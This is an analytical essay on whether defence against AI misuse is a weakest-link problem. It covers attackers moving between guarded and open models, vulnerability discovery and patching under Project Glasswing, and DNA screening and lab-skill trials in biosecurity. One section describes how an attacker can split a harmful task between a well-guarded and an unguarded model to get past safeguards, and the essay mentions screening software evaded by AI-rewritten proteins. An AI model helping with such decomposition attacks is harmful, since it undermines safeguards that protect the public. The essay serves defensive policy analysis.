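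If safeguards shut this criminal out of the best model, switching to an open model is worthwhile only with more than 250 targets. A gang with 10,000 targets will switch, but it can expect 200 successes instead of 500. The cost of switching therefore deters the small criminal, while the best model's lead in capability limits how much the gang gains from switching. That limit disappears as open models catch up.

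The cost of running an open model is unlikely to stop anyone. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, although the DeepSeek attempt made less progress. An attacker can rent an open model from a hosting company instead of buying hardware. The remaining obstacles are mostly setting up and learning a new tool, which matter less to an organized group than to someone acting alone.

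The minimum rule is too pessimistic if some attackers stay with a guarded model. Suppose 40 of 100 attackers stay and the other 60 go wherever safeguards are weakest. A safeguard that stops 90% of those who stay prevents 36 attacks, whereas under the minimum rule it would prevent none.

Guarded models also give developers a chance to catch attackers. If each session has a 2% chance of exposing the attacker, an operation that takes 50 sessions has only a 36% chance of going unnoticed. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers had Claude carry out much of the work without human direction. By then they had already broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But Anthropic could stop the attackers from using its model and improve its detection systems, which nobody could have done for a private copy of an open model.

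If a developer's model refuses at the first suspicious request, the attacker may leave for a model that nobody monitors. If the developer lets the attacker continue for a while, it may learn who the attacker and the targets are, but it also risks helping with the attack. The minimum rule leaves out this tradeoff because it measures only how hard it is to get help, not what happens to people who try.

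### When two safe models add up to an unsafe one

The minimum rule can overstate protection. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an attacker can sometimes split a harmful task between two models, neither of which would complete it alone. A strong, well-guarded model does a difficult part that looks harmless, and a weak, poorly guarded one does an easier part that is openly harmful. The models they tested are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

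Suppose the guarded model can do any task up to difficulty 9 but refuses openly harmful work, while the unguarded model refuses nothing but can only do tasks up to difficulty 5. If a task has a harmless-looking part of difficulty 8 and a harmful part of difficulty 4, a user can't complete it with either model alone but can with both. If the harmful part has difficulty 7, the user can't complete the task even with both models.

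So M has to include combinations of models as well as single ones, and testing each model separately can overestimate protection. It can also overestimate how long a lead over open-weight models delays misuse, because an open-weight model may only need to catch up on the openly harmful part of the work. The guarded model's developer could try to close this gap by refusing more of the harmless-looking work, but this would also turn away many honest users. Looking for suspicious patterns across a user's requests may work better, although the developer still wouldn't see what the user does with the other model.

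### Where the minimum rule holds

The weakest-link rule fits best when an open-weight model can already do the task and the attacker is willing to set up the model. For example, one closed developer's extra safeguards will hardly slow organized criminals who write ordinary malware for use against thousands of targets, because the criminals can keep using copies of an open model for as long as it remains useful.

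The weakest-link rule fits less well when success depends on having the best available model. A group's skill and resources don't determine whether it will choose a less guarded model. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used a guarded model even though they could build elaborate software around it. For the hardest tasks, the least guarded of the leading models sets the level of protection until an open model catches up. The rule also fits poorly for people who use whatever model they already have, because the safeguards on that model matter most for them.

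Once an open-weight model can do a task, no developer can raise the minimum level of protection again by improving its own safeguards. But other defenders can make the task harder. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Once a user installs the fix, the attack no longer works on their browser, even though the model is as capable as before.

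## Is defense against AI-assisted intrusion a weakest-link problem?

When nobody can guard the attacker's AI model, defenders can still fix the software that the attacker wants to break into. Somebody has to find the flaw, a maintainer has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. If any of that fails, a user's security team may still catch the intruder. These jobs follow different aggregation rules, and the rule for a job can change with what one is trying to protect:

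| Job | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|
| Finding one particular flaw | Best shot |
| Finding all the flaws in a program | Total effort, minus duplicate finds |
| Writing the patch | Best shot across a component's users, close to weakest link across a product's components |
| Installing the patch | Weakest link inside a connected network, close to total effort across separate organizations |
| Detecting and stopping intruders | Barriers in series |

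### Finding the flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

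The restricted release was in effect a bet that defense is a best-shot problem. Anthropic gave the best available vulnerability finder to the defenders whose software the most people rely on, before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

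By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. After one finder had reported that flaw, a second report of it would have added nothing.

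Finding all of a program's flaws is closer to a total-effort problem, except where finders find the same flaws. Some overlap has already occurred. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Free riding hasn't held this stage back much. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, partly because its own systems run on them. One party with a large enough stake did a lot of searching that benefits everyone, much as the best-shot model predicts.

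### Writing the patches

In those open-source projects, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 probably serious flaws by May 22. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Companies fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model. That figure isn't directly comparable to the open-source one, because it includes minor flaws and many of the open-source reports were only a few weeks old. But the gap remains when the open-source count also includes minor flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed open-source totals for the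 same day of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched.

Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the work. A company can tell its engineers to fix its code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anyone can propose a patch to an open-source project, but only its maintainers can accept and release it. Patching is therefore a best-shot problem among a handful of people, and if they are busy, an outsider can replace them only by maintaining a separate copy of the code.

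The rule changes if the aim is to protect a whole product. Suppose a hospital's records program contains 100 open-source components, and an attacker can use a serious flaw in any of them. If each component independently has a 1% chance of containing an unpatched serious flaw, the program has only about a 37% chance of containing none.

Each component is an alternative route for attackers, so a product is no safer than its least maintained component if attackers can reach it. Often they can't, or the vendor can replace or isolate that component, so a weaker-link model describes most products better than a strict weakest-link model.

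The maintainers' time is the scarcest resource. Several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, reports that 88,601 flaws were published worldwide in 2026 by October 29, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

Some projects temporarily paused their security work. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the vulnerability team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all security operations from September 17 to October 6. It followed the example of curl, a common tool for transferring data, which had announced a similar pause, the "Summer of Bliss", in June. The OpenJS team had published 146 flaws that year by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching.

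The pause did no visible harm. The team watched for emergencies, none came, and Gascón presents the break as a way to keep going in the long run. The pause is still good evidence of limited capacity, because AI can multiply the reports within months, faster than anyone can find more experienced volunteers. From October 26, curl accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Public reporting lets more people help fix those flaws, but it also lets attackers read about them.

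More engineers would help, but some patches are hard even for people who have time. On October 21, maintainers of the programming language PHP patched two critical flaws. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) notes that PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. Follow-up work on a 2024 security audit had already found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws, but fixing it safely still took deep expertise and difficult choices about compatibility with third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation acknowledged weaknesses in its decision-making as well as a lack of resources.

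### 217 fixes or 629?

How far behind the maintainers are is in dispute. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists the following totals for November 2, here next to those for May:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September.

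Both numbers come from Anthropic. VulnCheck took its 217 from a ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Each finding appears at first only as a coded fingerprint, which outsiders can later check against the published details. In November, 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked "fixed". The 629 on the dashboard are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick, a German technology site that compared the two, treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

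The ledger may simply lag, since Anthropic reveals an entry's details only after giving maintainers time to fix the flaw. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, had noticed the mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 fixes, and he suspected careless bookkeeping.

Whatever the cause, the ledger and the dashboard show very different trends. Between his September and November posts, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. The 629 looks like the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's own tracking also supports this. It found 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, although a flaw can get a number before it gets a patch.

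VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which are unconfirmed flaws flagged by a model. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, up from 6% in May. But the number of reported flaws without a patch also tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

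VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick points out that VulnCheck's post ends with an advertisement for its own products. KIberblick thinks this explains the post's sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells security scans.

VulnCheck has a strong case about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic's figure of 94% true positives covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without that review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg told his followers 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

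Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates that VulnCheck cites are therefore weak evidence for its claim that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's findings wait.

Anthropic's figures suggest wasted work. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. By November, the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. Volunteers may have had to read about the same flaw more than once.

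### Getting patches onto machines

A patch can fail to reach users even after a maintainer has written it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that maintainers have added to a project's development version but not to the released versions that people run. Such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That also helps attackers, because the fix is public but users can't install it yet.

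Once a patch is out, a user who is slow to install it endangers others only if they share a network. In Verizon's data, the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

Attackers targeting PHP didn't wait that long. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports the first attempts on October 17, four days before the patches, and mass activity soon after the release. Details had leaked before the planned announcement, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. The outcome seems to have been milder than the 70% figure suggests. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes real exploitation but not the mass attacks that were expected. Scanning many servers for a flaw is much easier than gaining useful access to each one.

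Sometimes one party can install a patch for many others. A hosting company that updates PHP on its servers protects all the websites on them, including those whose owners have never heard of the flaw. OpenSSF therefore asks vendors and hosting providers to make updating easy by default, so that customers don't need expert knowledge. As with botnets and internet providers, a few large companies can then handle the patching that thousands of small ones would do unevenly.

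A better design can also leave users with less to do. In the same week as the PHP patches, it emerged that anyone could work out eight secret keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, removed eMudhra from the list of authorities their software trusts. But some servers use the operating system's list instead, and their operators would have had to remove eMudhra from it themselves. Gascón wrote a patch that makes Node.js reject the eight keys whatever list a server uses. Operators would still need to install the new version, but they wouldn't need to know which list their servers use.

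### Catching intruders who get in

Detection doesn't depend on which flaw the attacker used. Suppose a hospital has 20 unpatched flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding and using each one. The attacker gets in 88% of the time. Patching five flaws lowers this to 79%, and patching ten lowers it to 65%. If the hospital instead leaves all 20 unpatched, and its security team stops half of all intruders before they do damage, attacks succeed 44% of the time. To do as well through patching alone, the hospital would have to fix 15 of the 20.

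Patching and the security team also work well together. With ten flaws patched and the same team, attacks succeed 33% of the time. This figure assumes that the team catches intruders equally well however they got in, and that it acts quickly. An AI-assisted attacker who needs an hour instead of nine days gives the team far fewer chances to catch them.

Anthropic recommends barriers of this kind for the period when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. They include stricter default settings, multifactor authentication and detailed logs, all of which help even if a patch arrives late. AI can also strengthen the barriers. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

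Free riding is a smaller problem here than in the search for flaws, because a hospital that catches an intruder mainly protects itself. It also protects anyone the intruder could have reached through its network, so they have some reason to leave catching intruders to the hospital.

### Can finding more flaws make things worse?

Finding a flaw does no harm as long as the finding stays secret, because the flaw was already in the code. But a published patch shows attackers where to look, which is how GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can also work from smaller public clues, so keeping a flaw secret while maintainers prepare a release protects users less than it used to.

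Suppose 1,000 hospitals with separate networks run a program that has a serious flaw. If no defender looks for the flaw, attackers have a 30% chance of finding it this year and being able to break into all 1,000, so 300 hospitals are exposed on average. If a defender finds it and the maintainers publish a patch, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw, but they can only break into hospitals that are slow to install the patch. If 20% are slow, 200 hospitals are exposed and the search has helped, but if 40% are slow, 400 are exposed and the search has done harm, at least this year.

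So publishing a patch reduces exposure if the share of users who are slow to install it is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. AI raises both numbers. If better models raise that chance from 30% to 90%, publishing the patch becomes worthwhile even if 40% of users are slow. But if AI also lets attackers build an attack within a day of the patch, many users who used to install patches in time will now be too slow.

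Publication can do harm much more easily in connected networks. If the 1,000 hospitals share networks in groups of ten, and only 5% of hospitals are slow, about 40% of the groups contain at least one slow member. That exceeds the 30% risk from leaving the flaw alone.

The example is too pessimistic in some respects. A flaw that nobody finds this year will still be there next year, when attackers have better models. Attackers also don't use every flaw they hear about. VulnCheck found attacks in the wild on only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that publishing a flaw rarely helps attackers, or that users installed the patches in time, since an attack that never happens leaves no record. The risk from publishing seems small for most flaws. Flaws in software like PHP are a worrying exception,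 because it runs on so many servers that attackers have a reason to act quickly.

Withholding the findings creates the opposite risk. In June, VulnCheck asked how many of the backlogged flaws attackers would find and exploit before Anthropic got to them. Secrecy doesn't protect users from an attacker with a similar model, and Anthropic forecast that many companies would have one within a year.

On balance, the case for concentrated discovery is convincing where the finder can also fix the code, as Mozilla and the other partners can. Billions of people get safer software, and few of them need to know about it. For open-source code maintained by a couple of overworked volunteers, more findings may do little except lengthen the list of bugs to fix, so the order and pace of the reports matter a great deal. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to contact a project before sending it a large batch of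 findings, and to include a draft patch when it has one.

### Where the next dollar does most

The jobs also depend on one another like the stations of an assembly line. A flaw stops being dangerous only after it has passed through all of them, so the slowest station limits how many flaws defenders can close each week. From the dashboard's totals for May and November, one can work out the average speeds:

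| Open-source flaws, May 22 to November 2 | Average per week |
|---|---|
| New candidates | 640 |
| New reports to maintainers | 150 |
| New patches | 23 |

At 23 patches a week, the 4,458 reported flaws without a patch would take almost four years to clear, even if no new reports came in. The actual time is probably shorter, because some of the reports are wrong and maintainers will decide not to fix others. Doubling the search would add about 640 candidates a week but might add no patches. An engineer who could get one more patch released each week would raise the weekly total by about 4%.

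Searching for more flaws has some value even when patching is the bottleneck, because maintainers can fix the most dangerous ones first, but only if somebody ranks the list well. Claude's severity ratings exactly matched those of the outside firms 88% of the time, but maintainers tended to rate flaws as less severe. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a flaw that looks severe in the code may hardly matter in practice.

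Finders can take over some of this checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which staff at GitHub and Microsoft sifted several thousand AI findings and privately sent six projects only the 99 that held up. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It credits its careful checking and the proof it attaches to each report. KIberblick averaged eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so volume doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The choice of projects might, and KIberblick stands to benefit from the comparison.

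A funder trying to protect the most people should therefore pay for checking and patching before more discovery, starting with components that many products contain and few people maintain. AI can do part of that work. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. But credits can't pay for a person who knows which extensions a patch will break, and PHP needed that person's judgment more than another scan.

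A hospital spending money on its own security can't do much to hurry PHP's maintainers, and if it pays for a search for flaws, nearly all the benefit goes to others. It gets more from installing patches sooner and from catching intruders who come in through flaws that have no patch yet. If it shares a network with a clinic that takes three months to install patches, its best investment may be to send someone to update the clinic's servers.

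## Is defense against biological misuse a weakest-link problem?

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to learn how, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Each step is a barrier, and failing at any one ends the plot. But many parties may guard the same barrier. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, for example, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity.

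If the barriers are independent, the attacker's chance of success is

P = p(knowledge) × p(materials) × p(skill) × p(release)

where each p is the chance of getting past that barrier. One strong barrier can therefore be enough, because P is close to zero if any p is. Within a barrier, the guards are alternative routes, and the least careful one can let the attacker through.

If every p is 20%, an invented figure, P is 0.16%. If AI then removes the knowledge barrier, raising p(knowledge) to 100%, P rises to 0.8%. DNA suppliers could cancel that increase by cutting p(materials) from 20% to 4%, even though they don't control AI models. But the same AI may weaken several barriers at once. Without the suppliers' cut, if AI also raises p(skill) from 20% to 60%, P reaches 2.4%, fifteen times the original.

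| Barrier | Main guards | Rule among the guards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI developers | Weakest link among models that can do the task |
| Materials | DNA suppliers | Weakest link, or weaker-link if attackers can't tell who screens |
| Laboratory skill | Mainly the difficulty of the work | Weakest link among laboratories, if attackers can hire the skill |
| Release | Police and intelligence agencies | Close to total effort, since any lead may expose the plot |

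### DNA suppliers as alternative routes

Before filling an order for synthetic DNA, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene and found none as promising as this screening. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows the supplier what the customer wants and who they are.

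A supplier that ships DNA without screening orders undermines the screening done by all the others, and it has little reason to change. It alone would pay for its screening, while everyone would share the benefit. If its DNA caused harm, investigators might never trace it back to the supplier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that companies that skip screening also gain a cost advantage over those that screen.

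That advantage comes mostly from customer checks. IFP cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, a human check equals 7% to 20% of the price, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

In the weakest-link model, a careless supplier resembles the clinic with v = 2, except that it loses even less when protection fails. Suppliers willing to screen can't make up for this by screening harder, so they want a rule that binds everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter asking Congress for such a rule. Its signers include American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

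NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members of an industry group that screens orders voluntarily hold about 80% of the world market. An attacker's chance of reaching a supplier that screens could be much lower. Suppose 20 of 200 suppliers hold 80% of the market, and only those 20 screen. A typical order then has an 80% chance of going to a supplier that screens, but an attacker who picks a supplier at random has only a 10% chance of reaching one. The share of suppliers that screen and the quality of their screening are better measures of security than market share, and IFP considers both too low.

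### Can partial screening work?

IFP nevertheless thinks the weakest-link view is wrong about how screening works. If attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, some won't risk ordering. A blocked order can also lead the police to the customer. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

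A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever suppliers use it. After each blocked order, the attacker tries another supplier at random, unless an arrest or fear ends the plot. If c is the chance that a supplier blocks an order, and r is the chance that a block ends the plot, the attacker eventually gets the material with probability

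(1 − c) / (1 − c(1 − r))

| Share of suppliers that screen | Blocks have no consequences | Half of blocks end the plot | Half of blocks end the plot, but the attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 18% |

Partial screening does nothing to stop a persistent attacker who faces no consequences or knows which suppliers screen. Otherwise it helps, and each additional supplier that screens helps more than the one before. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 12 points. IFP's more detailed model, which also includes attackers who are deterred from ordering at all, shows a similar pattern. In that model, screening does little until more than half of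 suppliers take part, so IFP aims for 80% participation by 2030.

IFP is right that protection can be stronger than the worst supplier's screening, provided that suppliers report blocked orders and the police act on them. Its comparison with car theft is less convincing. A professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter sooner or later, whereas an attacker may need only one successful purchase. IFP accepts that some risk would remain even if 90% of suppliers screened.

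### Which rules are binding?

In the United States, the binding rule is a condition of research funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy to replace its 2024 framework, which had relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and RNA and for benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

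To qualify, suppliers must use screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

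Federal policy on gene synthesis screening doesn't bind privately funded buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. Congress is considering bills that would bind them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. It would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, and would test suppliers with audits and simulated attacks.

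Neither the UK nor the EU required screening when IFP published its plan in June 2026. The UK had named mandatory screening a priority, and the EU had included it in its planned Biotech Act. IFP cites an estimate that a British mandate would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

US research funding can change how foreign suppliers screen orders. IFP spoke with a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening around the world in this way, without a treaty.

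About 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. If all three required screening and every supplier complied, screening would cover 69% of suppliers. To reach IFP's target of 80%, just over a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen. This weakest-link problem is much easier than the one AI models pose, because governments have to reach a limited number of known companies, most of them in a few places.

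The US policy conflicts with one part of IFP's strategy. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of certified suppliers, since funded laboratories need to know where they may buy. IFP warned against such lists because they help attackers identify which suppliers to avoid. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this conflict, at least within the United States.

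### A shared fix for screening tools

Many suppliers can use the same screening software, so one flaw can affect all of them and one repair can help them all. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed some of them. According to IFP, developers have since patched the software. In laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, rewritten versions didn't reliably keep their function.

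As with other software, writing the patch is a best-shot problem, while installing it is closer to a weakest-link problem. IFP doesn't consider AI-designed sequences the most urgent problem as long as some suppliers don't screen at all.

Developers of protein-design tools could make screening easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an experimental Google DeepMind watermark that leaves the function of AI-designed proteins intact. It would help suppliers recognize these proteins, but only if the design tool applied the watermark.

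Screening may become less useful. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the new US policy a big step but warn that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They work at Sentinel Bio, which has long championed screening, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

### Does laboratory skill still stop novices?

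AI has already weakened the knowledge barrier. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for those tests. The public version has safeguards, but an attacker may be able to avoid them by using an open-weight model.

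Beginners can use this knowledge for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and their percentage of correct answers was about 3.5 times as high. AI made no clear difference on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

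*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps as much with physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

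Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without their safety filters. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available toward the end.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 69% | 55% |

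The difference in the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. But the AI group got further at almost every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

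The trial makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The team expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested only novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

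Some of the failures that looked like poor laboratory skill were due to bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined a task in which participants had to choose materials before starting hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

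The success rate of the hands-on step may therefore have been 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 participants had started correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been the most skilled. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

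In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue that people overestimate the skill barrier. They say beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks, while expert judgment takes years. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants in each group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but only 9 of the 153 completed the core tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

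Laboratory skill was therefore still a separate barrier for novices in mid-2025, though probably a weaker one than the trial's headline result suggests. Better advice has probably weakened it further since then, but how much is uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing Beam, comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices with a written plan. That trial had no statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, but Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

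The comparison with Kimi K3 is consistent with the minimum rule for AI models, under which a new model lowers protection only if it helps attackers more than existing models do.

AI could also let people do laboratory work without learning the skills themselves. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build it, prepare the chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the research doesn't establish that novices could use it for dangerous work.

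If automated laboratories become common, people may be able to buy laboratory skill much as they now buy DNA. Many laboratories would then control access to that skill, and the one that checked its customers least would be the easiest to misuse. Monrad and colleagues are starting a program to secure automated laboratories and contract research companies.

Even a large increase in novices' skill may not raise the overall danger by as much, because the other barriers remain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their judgment deserves some caution, since forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

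### Vaccines, early warning and clean air

If an attack gets past every barrier, other defenders can still reduce the harm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detection, response and resilience as well as prevention. Detection, response and resilience work whichever supplier or AI model the attacker used, and they also help against natural outbreaks.

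Discovering a vaccine or drug is a best-shot problem, because one that works can serve everyone, or a better-shot problem if a second one still helps, as with polio. Producing and delivering the doses is closer to a total-effort problem, because it takes factories, nurses and refrigerators however good the discovery is. IFP notes that even with the fastest vaccine rollout in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage against COVID-19.

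Early-warning surveillance is partly a total-effort problem and partly a weakest-link problem. Every clinic that tests patients and every city that tests its wastewater adds to the chance of noticing an outbreak early. But the warning can come late if the outbreak starts where there is little testing.

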